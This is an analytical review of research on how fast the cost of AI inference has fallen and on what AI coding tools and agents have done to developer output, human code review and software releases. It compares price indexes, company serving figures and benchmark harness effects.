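Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest prices any provider charged for it. They fitted an equation to estimate how this cost changed over time for a given score. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost.

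| Benchmark | Times cheaper per year | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Practice AIME problems | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models | too few models |

The researchers summarise this as a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software result is based on only 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no fall.

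To separate the causes, they assumed that open-weight models sell at close to cost, because any company can host them. On this assumption, if closed models get cheaper faster than open ones, the difference comes from shrinking profit margins. To remove the effect of cheaper hardware, they used an earlier estimate that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls by 30 percent a year, which makes computing 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times cheaper each year. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2.

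Gundlach and colleagues attribute this remaining factor of about 3 to algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Because it is a remainder, it includes any error in the other two factors. If the companies that host open models cut their margins, for example, the resulting price drop would appear as algorithmic progress.

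The remainder also depends heavily on which models the sample includes. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than the hardware trend alone would predict. The researchers attribute this to developers optimising many models for other goals, such as response time. The main sample excludes new models that were no improvement, which probably makes progress look faster. Buyers who choose carefully would see a rate closer to the main sample's.

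### What happened to prices per token

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. The matched-model index fell by 7 percent a year and the hedonic index by 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent for the hedonic index.

The average list price rose by about 7 percent a year over this period. The whole fall in price at constant quality came from new models that were more capable than older ones but cost about as much. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the price records. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall.

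Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly data from OpenRouter on how many tokens each model processes. From February 2024 to October 2026, the price of a fixed level of quality fell by 71 percent a year. The average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year, so buyers took most of the gain as better models instead of lower prices.

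Providers rarely cut a model's price after release. In the OpenRouter data, the matched-model index fell by 14 percent a year when every model counted equally, but rose by about 11 percent when popular models counted for more. The rise came from two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developers ended low introductory prices. An operator who never changes models can therefore miss almost all of the price decline.

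### Reconciling the estimates

| Source | What the estimate follows | Period | Annual fall | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | List prices of the same models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | 1.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | List prices of the same models, counted equally | February 2024 to October 2026 | 14% | 1.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average price paid per token | February 2024 to October 2026 | 17% | 1.2 |
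| Zhu | Price per token at constant quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price per token at constant quality, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 71% | 3.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given benchmark score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 79–91% | 4.7–11.7 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 92% | 13 |

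The two hedonic estimates, 40 and 71 percent, measure nearly the same thing, and the different periods they cover do not clearly explain the gap. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, dates the start of a price war to May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 entered the market at $0.14 per million input tokens. The data used by Zhang and colleagues include that month, while Zhu's main index starts later. But a simpler version of Zhu's index that starts in February 2024 fell by only 21 to 23 percent a year, and the intervals included zero.

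Weighting by use is a more likely explanation. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found that prices fell 86 percent a year when all models counted equally and 95 percent when those with more traffic counted for more. An unweighted index includes many poor-value models that few people use.

The gap between 5 to 10 times and 13 times a year is easier to explain. Gundlach and colleagues' data end in November 2025, before GPT-5.6 Luna and the sudden drop in FrontierMath costs, and their interval for the AIME problems includes 13. Both studies found that the cost of high performance falls fastest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that cost falls by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7 for the lowest, so an average depends on how many high performance levels it includes.

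The slow fall in the lowest price per token is harder to explain. Zhu found that this price fell by 37 percent a year (a factor of 1.6) among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 57 percent a year (a factor of 2.3) among those above the 75th percentile. Epoch AI's measure could fall faster if newer models need fewer tokens or less reasoning. It also uses one benchmark at a time, so a cheap model that does well on that benchmark but poorly elsewhere can set the price, while Zhu requires a high capability estimate across many benchmarks. The price records don't show how much each of these differences matters.

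### How contaminated benchmarks affect the figures

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The fixed-score method is particularly vulnerable to contamination because a single cheap model with an inflated score is enough to lower the measured price. Distilled models would also lower it if, as Epoch AI suspects, they do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

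Zhu checked the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. On six of the nine that could be tested, models from different years scored differently even when their overall capability was similar. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between older and newer models.

Removing those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it made the price index fall more slowly. With all ten benchmarks, the index fell by 40 to 59 percent a year across three methods of handling measurement error. Without the six suspect ones, it fell by 29 to 32 percent a year, and two of the three intervals included no fall. Under the simplest method, a fixed step up the capability scale multiplied the price by 2.7 with all ten benchmarks but by only 1.6 without the six. New models were still more capable, but their improvement counted for less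 in the index. A leaderboard that ranks models well can therefore be a poor basis for measuring price changes.

The result also depends on where the prices come from. An earlier version of Zhu's study reported a fall of 52 percent a year. That version included August 2026, when prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, and much of that month's apparent fall came from the change of source.

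### Margins, subsidies and discounts

A price can fall even if the cost of serving a model stays the same. If a model costs $1 to run and its provider cuts the price from $3 to $1.20 when rivals appear, the price falls by 60 percent without any technical progress. Something like this may have happened with early reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek offered R1 for $0.55, and Du concludes that o1's high price reflected market power. Some of the gap could also have come from a cheaper design.

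Investors' money can hold prices below cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, argued that prices would fall much more slowly if the figures included AI companies' losses. But subsidies make prices fall faster than costs only if they cover a growing share of those costs. If providers always charged half of what a request cost them, prices and costs would fall at the same rate. Public price lists don't show whether the subsidized share grew.

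List prices also leave out discounts for cached input, delayed processing and large contracts. The prices buyers actually paid fell faster than list prices if these discounts grew, and more slowly if they shrank.

### Why no single lever gets the credit

Prices alone can't show how much each cause contributed to a price drop. If a company releases a model that matches an older one's score at a tenth of the price, the new model might be a distilled mixture-of-experts model with 4-bit weights, running with a better drafter on newer chips, and the company might also be accepting a smaller profit.

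Even complete cost records would not determine a unique share of the savings for each method, because the methods interact. For example, speculative decoding can speed up a quantized model less than an unquantized one, so its share depends on whether it is counted before or after quantization.

Studies disagree about how much of the fall in prices came from hardware. Gundlach and colleagues allow for hardware getting 1.43 times cheaper each year, but Du estimates that hardware contributed almost nothing and that software and model design account for the entire fall. Du's figure is also what remains after other factors are subtracted, and the study uses only 62 price records, compiled by hand.

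Du also reports that the prices of flagship models show almost no trend, while those of economy models halve about every 13 months. But the study defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A model whose price drops to $5 or less leaves the group, which would hide a fall in prices.

In the price records, most of the gains seem to reach buyers through new models. In a 2025 study, Erol and colleagues found that new models did more to lower the cost of a correct answer than majority voting or self-refinement, in which a model revises its own work. Small models mattered most for simple calculations, large models for questions that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for hard mathematics. These results don't show how much of the gain comes from scaling, because a new small model may be cheap thanks to distillation or quantization.

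Improvements to serving software, such as better drafting or batching, can make an existing model cheaper to run, but the stable prices in the matched-model figures suggest that providers seldom pass the saving on directly. They may keep it as profit, offer faster responses, or use it to set a lower price for the next model. A large reduction in running costs measured in an experiment may therefore not lower the price that buyers of that model pay.

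### The price of a completed task

The evidence is weakest for the cost per completed task. Zhu estimated the model's part of this cost with an index that multiplies each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Three versions of the index gave results ranging from a fall of 38 percent a year to a rise of 120 percent a year, and every uncertainty interval included zero change.

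The main problem was that Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in July or August 2026, and had to apply them to all earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. Zhu therefore states that the data cannot be used to test Epoch AI's thirteenfold decline, and has withdrawn a per-task result from the first version of the study.

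The cost of checking answers may not fall as fast as the cost of the model. If a person spends 50 cents' worth of time checking each answer in the GPQA example, the combined cost of an attempt and its check falls from 80 cents to about 50, a factor of only 1.6, even though the model became 725 times cheaper. Even a free model would save almost nothing more, so further savings have to come from cheaper checks or fewer failed attempts.

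## Evidence from systems in use

A few operators have published figures on what their services cost to run. Researchers have also studied how companies use AI and what they gain from it.

### Energy per Gemini prompt

In May 2025, a typical text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a 100-watt television uses in nine seconds. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated this from power readings of the machines that serve Gemini, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. The AI chips used 58 percent of the energy and their host computers used 25 percent. The rest went to idle machines kept ready for busy periods and to overhead such as cooling. The estimate falls to 0.10 watt-hours when it includes only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, so a test that measures only busy chips can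 miss more than half of the energy.

The energy used for a typical Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. It lists mixture-of-experts designs, quantization, speculative decoding and distillation among the causes, but doesn't say how much of the reduction came from each. Google divides the emissions from making its hardware among prompts by machine time. A typical prompt's share of these emissions also fell steeply, so its computing cost probably fell a great deal too.

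Average energy per prompt may have fallen much less than the reported figure, because of how Google defines a typical prompt. It ranks its models by average energy per prompt, finds the model that serves the middle prompt, and reports that model's average. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one uses 5, and the small model's share of prompts grows from 40 to 60 percent. The reported figure would fall 25-fold, but the average would fall only from 3.1 to 2.1 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts distort the average, but Google still has to supply the energy for those prompts. The figure also leaves out training, users' devices and external networks.

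### What DeepSeek spent in a day

DeepSeek published figures covering 24 hours of its V3 and R1 service in February 2025. According to a copy on Atlas Cloud's website, the service used an average of 226.75 machines, each with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would have cost $87,072 for the day. The models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3 percent of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens.

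A machine read about 73,700 tokens a second or wrote about 14,800, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. At those speeds, the day's reading would need about 95 machines and the writing about 131, which matches the total. Reading therefore cost about 6 cents per million tokens, including cached ones, and writing about 30 cents.

If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have earned $562,027 a day, or 545 percent more than the GPU rent. Its actual revenue was much lower because V3 cost less than R1 and DeepSeek charged for only some of its services, according to ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*. The comparison also leaves out the cost of staff and training.

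At night, DeepSeek moved idle machines to research and training. This cut the service's bill by 18 percent from the $106,752 it would have cost to reserve the peak number of 278 machines all day. The value of the cache is harder to work out because DeepSeek did not say how much machine time it would have taken to process the 342 billion cached tokens.

DeepSeek's later test of a new drafter for speculative decoding, described earlier, comes closer to isolating the effect of one method, because Cheng and colleagues compared two drafters on the same models in live traffic. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has kept the new drafter in a later model and also uses it to generate text faster during training.

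### The report of halved costs at OpenAI

In mid-2026, OpenAI engineers told colleagues they had found a way to cut the cost of running existing models by more than half, according to one unnamed person cited in The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half*. OpenAI applied the techniques to ChatGPT for visitors without an account, and at one point needed only a couple of hundred GPUs to serve them.

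The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* points out that nobody has reported how many GPUs serving guests took before, so the current GPU count can't confirm the saving. Guests can use only a few of ChatGPT's features, so the saving may not carry over to the full product. The techniques are also unknown. The Information suggests quantization, caching, batching and routing, but any combination of these could halve the cost.

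### Why bills rose while token prices fell

The bill for using a language model is the number of tasks times the tokens per task times the price per token. Daily token use in the United States grew 100-fold in two years, according to the Straits Times commentary *Goodbye to tokenmaxxing and hello to token efficiency* (2026). If the average price paid per token fell by 17 percent a year, as Zhang and colleagues found on OpenRouter, total spending would have risen about 69-fold. Even if the average price had fallen by 71 percent a year, the rate at which the price of constant quality fell, spending would have risen more than eightfold. Prices would have had to fall by 90 percent a year to keep spending level.

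The commentary gives no source for the 100-fold growth figure, which includes both new users and heavier use by existing ones. It also reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited use, and that Amazon, Meta and Walmart also set limits.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed figures from one software company that gave its developers unlimited tokens. Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while the number of pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which other developers usually review before merging it. Spending per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold, to roughly $19.

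This exaggerates the growth in the company's total AI spending. In July 2025, the first month with records for Claude Code, many developers were still using another tool, Cursor, whose cost the figures leave out. The company dropped Cursor in February 2026, so some of the increase replaced spending on Cursor.

A rising bill can still be worth paying. At $100 an hour, $856 buys about eight and a half hours of a developer's time. Teams interviewed for another study, described next, considered the cost of running their agents negligible compared with the cost of the experts whose time the agents saved. When tokens get cheaper, a buyer who thinks this way has reason to use them for more work instead of cutting the budget.

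### How teams keep agents reliable

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed developers of 86 agents in full or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Reliability was the developers' main difficulty, and most of them dealt with it by limiting what the agent could do.

In the survey, 68 percent of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works out how to do each task but can't change the order.

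Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. Some agents could read a live system but not change it, so only an engineer could act on their suggestions. Others worked on a separate copy, where a program checked their changes before anyone applied them to the live system. Many teams released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were nearby.

Among the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, human review was the most common method (74 percent), followed by model judges (52 percent) and mechanical rules (42 percent). Many used more than one. With so few respondents, the 74 percent could be off by about 15 percentage points. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also used human reviewers. In some of these systems, the judge sent low-confidence answers to experts, who also read a random sample of the high-confidence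 ones. This saves labour, but the sample has to be large enough to show how often high-confidence answers are wrong.

Some methods that do well in experiments were rare among the teams. Fourteen of the 20 used models without any further training, partly because they might have to repeat the training when a new version of the model came out. Half combined several models. One team sent simple work to small models to save money, but another kept old models running because new ones broke its workflow. The cost of changing models can therefore offset some of the savings from falling prices.

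Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their professional networks and studied only agents that had reached users. Without data on abandoned projects, the study can't show that short workflows or human review explain why some projects succeeded and others failed. The figures are also a year old, and more capable models may now work for longer before a person steps in.

### A company that doubled its code changes

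He and colleagues show what can happen to human review when output grows quickly. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
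| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests became larger, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

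The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. They estimated that AI use at its April 2026 level raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the 2.09-fold increase occurred across all developers at about the same time. Some of it may also have come from AI, such as better models or automated reviewers.

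The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Based on the shares in the table, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number with no human review grew about ninefold.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next two weeks than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and people were reading a smaller share of the code. These measures also miss service failures and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

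Human review has declined less in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. This group's work already received less review before the agents arrived, so the agents explain only part of the difference from other contributors.

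### More code but fewer extra releases

Merged code still has to be released as a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of code changes.

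| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Software releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The widely quoted figures of 180 percent more coding activity and 30 percent more releases are the sums in the last column. They combine estimates from different groups of developers, so they don't describe one group that adopted all three tools. The release figure also leaves out any contribution from agents working alone. Among the agents that worked alongside developers, only Claude Code had a clear effect on releases, increasing them by 29 percent. The estimates for two rival tools were close to zero.

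Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The formula's numbers were chosen to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Lines of code grew by a factor of 3.28, so the formula gives a factor of 1.54 for files changed, close to the measured 1.51. Applying it four more times gives 1.09 for releases, against a measured 1.10.

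In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent, so faster code writing alone can add almost nothing more. Agents did better than the formula predicts because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. However, the formula holds human effort fixed at every stage, while developers could spend the time they save on testing or planning.

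Monthly releases of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but use of new apps did not rise, as measured by the total number of ratings they received in their first three months. The share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79 to 86 percent. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had no time to discover them. The data don't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may have benefited more.

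### Is checking the bottleneck?

A study by He and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that checking slows work down. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. They received slightly more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that the delay came from a shortage of reviewers' time rather than worse code.

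The company still doubled its output, because it let many changes through without human review. Human review therefore limits output only to the extent that a company requires it. A bank or hospital that required it for every change would have had to add reviewers or accept a smaller gain.

Formal review can explain only part of the pattern in the GitHub data. The biggest drop, from a 17-fold increase in lines of code to a 2.8-fold increase in commits, comes before anyone else reviews the work. The count of pull requests also includes those still waiting for review. Review by colleagues could contribute to the later gap between pull requests and releases, but so could planning, testing, fixed release dates or a shortage of ideas worth building. The human effort in the model includes design and coordination as well as review, so a good fit doesn't show which of them is scarce. Some of the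 early drop may also be because AI writes wordier code.

Evidence is mixed on whether experienced developers gain most from AI. They might be expected to if checking AI's code were the main limit, because they can judge code faster. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 programmers, which found that productivity gains went to experienced ones. A study by He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers, and Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains for less active developers, who are not necessarily less experienced.

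Checking is therefore one of several plausible bottlenecks. Researchers could test this more directly by giving extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams and measuring whether those teams release more working software.

### What observation without a control group leaves open

Google and OpenAI compared their services before and after a change, without a control. Their models, users and hardware may all have changed too, so these comparisons can show that a service became cheaper to run, but not how much of the saving came from a particular method.

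The two studies of developers had comparison groups, but people chose whether to use AI. Someone who starts a busy project may adopt a new tool and write more code in the same month, even if the tool doesn't help. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two coding products without AI. One had no lasting effect, and the other was followed by a 23 percent rise in commits, much less than the 109 percent for AI agents that work alongside developers. The team's estimates of the average gain from adopting AI ranged from 14 to 42 percent, depending on the statistical method. Both papers cite a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower, although current tools are far more capable.

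The studies also differ on why the gains grew over time. He et al. found that output rose as developers used AI more, and that AI users gained no more than non-users after new models came out. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, so the comparison with non-users was imprecise. Demirer et al. followed developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks and found that their gains rose sharply when a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, was released. Autocomplete users, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models caused the growth, but the developers were also gaining experience with Claude Code, and the harness around the model may have improved.

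## How the gains compare with those from larger models

One method may raise a single benchmark score by ten points, while a larger model may raise many scores by two points each. Researchers need a common unit to compare these gains.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured improvements by the amount of training they replace. They took a model's score with a lever and estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that reached the same score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is

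training computation needed without the lever ÷ training computation actually used

A lever that lets a model match one trained with five times as much computation has a gain of 5.

Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the gain was more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools added only about 0.1 percent to the computation needed to train it.

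Another estimate puts the gain at more than 26-fold for a verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions to a mathematics problem. Training the verifier took very little computation, but each answer took about 200 times as much as it did without the verifier, compared with 26 times for a model 26 times as large. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes two. If the small model was trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, the extra computation per answer would cancel out the computation saved in training after about 130 billion tokens of selected answers. DeepSeek's service generated more than that in one day in February 2025.

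The measure also depends heavily on the task. Training a model on human examples and preferences produced a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions, but no gain on many other language benchmarks. Extra training computation tends to help on all kinds of tasks, so a calculator with a gain of 20 is worth much less than 20 times the training computation. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and don't have high confidence in any single estimate.

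Later work has mostly refined the measure. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that help at any scale from those that help only with more computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single number with a function of the training budget, because a better training method may save much more on a large model than on a small one. A gain measured on a small model may therefore not hold for a frontier model.

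*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) roughly estimates that larger training runs and better training algorithms together were worth more than a tenfold increase in computation each year. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after initial training added a further factor of 3 a year, which would be about a third of the total on a logarithmic scale. But this category includes extra training as well as levers. Also, most of the techniques behind the historical evidence date from 2022 and 2023.

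### Progress at a fixed cost

Better scores have often come with higher running costs. To see how much of the progress went along with higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues fitted two more equations to their data:

log-odds of the score = constant + b × time

log-odds of the score = constant + b × time + c × log of the cost of running the benchmark

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If b is smaller in the second equation, scores rose more slowly at a fixed cost than they did overall.

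In the main sample, b fell from 1.30 to 0.68 a year on GPQA Diamond. A model starting at 50 percent would reach 79 percent after a year at the first rate and 66 percent at the second. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was therefore associated with higher inference spending. The drop was smaller on the other two benchmarks, from 2.6 to 2.2 for competition mathematics and from 1.1 to 0.89 for the small software sample.

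These figures don't show whether the extra money paid for a larger model, longer reasoning or both. The GPQA result also disappears when the sample includes only the seven record-setting models. With so few models, and costs that tended to rise over time, the equations can hardly separate the effect of time from that of cost.

The cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of a fixed level of performance fell. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next record score takes a hundred times as much inference, that score costs ten times as much as the last one. Buyers who could wait paid much less for similar performance. On the mathematics benchmark, models that cost $0.10 to run did about as well as $1.00 models had three months earlier.

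### How much a harness can matter

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal for itself. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1 percent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

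OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two changes to the test harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth as many output tokens. In July, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off.

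| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted harness also saved money. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model at low reasoning effort scored 17.5 percent for $38,166 on the standard harness and 98.0 percent for $21,298 on the adapted one. Part of this gain comes from keeping the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's own products do but the standard harness does not. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the standard harness to compare all companies' models under the same conditions.

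With the two settings, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent, well below the newer GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent without them, although the two models were tested on different games. A more specialised harness improved the score about as much as the next generation of models did. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games. The system gave Sol a second try at higher reasoning effort on games where it scored below 80 and kept the better result. Developers can study the public games, so the harness may suit those games better than new ones.

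### The case against scaling, and the replies

Sara Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that adding training computation brings declining and less predictable returns. Small models now often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, thanks to better data, better training methods and more computation at inference.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) offers some support for declining returns. Since 2020, the computation used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Since September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by a steady 14 points a year. The same yearly gain has therefore come with a several-fold increase in computation, and better algorithms also contributed to that gain.

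A small new model that beats a large old one shows only that methods have improved, and the same methods might help a large new model even more. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best scores developers could reach after further training rose consistently with the computation used in initial training. Equal gains on an index can also become more and more valuable to users. Sinha and colleagues calculated that a small gain in accuracy on each step of a task can let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

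Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. It cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. Something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. In July, Zeng and colleagues needed a harness with a built-in method for analysing games. By September, GPT-6 Astra could score 99.9 percent with only general-purpose memory features. When ARC Prize let it run code in another test, it wrote its own planners and search programs.

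However, Sutton's argument applies to more than larger models. His essay names both search and learning as methods that improve with computation, and making many attempts and keeping one that passes an exact check is a form of search. The argument counts more against methods that depend on human design, such as fixed workflows and instructions written for one model's weaknesses. Those can still bring enough benefit to justify building them before a better model makes them unnecessary.

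*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the calls an agent makes are repetitive and limited in scope, so models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters can handle them. By its figures, a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. It estimates that small models could handle 40 to 70 percent of the calls in three open-source agents. If 60 percent of calls moved to a model that cost a twentieth as much, and all calls were equally long, the bill would fall by 57 percent.

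Those shares are estimates from reading how the agents work, not results of replacing the models. The estimates also leave the hardest calls to large models, and on hard tasks small models can score far lower. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Anthropic's low-cost Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version of the benchmark, against 98.5 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. On ARC-AGI-3, Haiku scored 2.8 percent, while Fable scored 81.2 percent even on the standard harness, according to Faisal. An agent that handles both kinds of task would still need the larger model.

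### Will inference costs stay high?

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning, which has driven much recent progress, mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs. Users have to pay for those outputs every time they use the model. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but the cost of inference grows with use.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. In a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model, using 100 times more compute for inference raised the score on competition mathematics from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Because this gain was roughly half as large, matching the gain from inference would take two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times as much training compute.

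In a February 2026 reply, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, which someone has to pay for, but doubts that the cost will stay high. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

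Denain also considers the 10,000 figure weakly supported. OpenAI's chart had few data points and no numbers on its computation axis. In another study, at a much smaller scale, a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in reinforcement learning.

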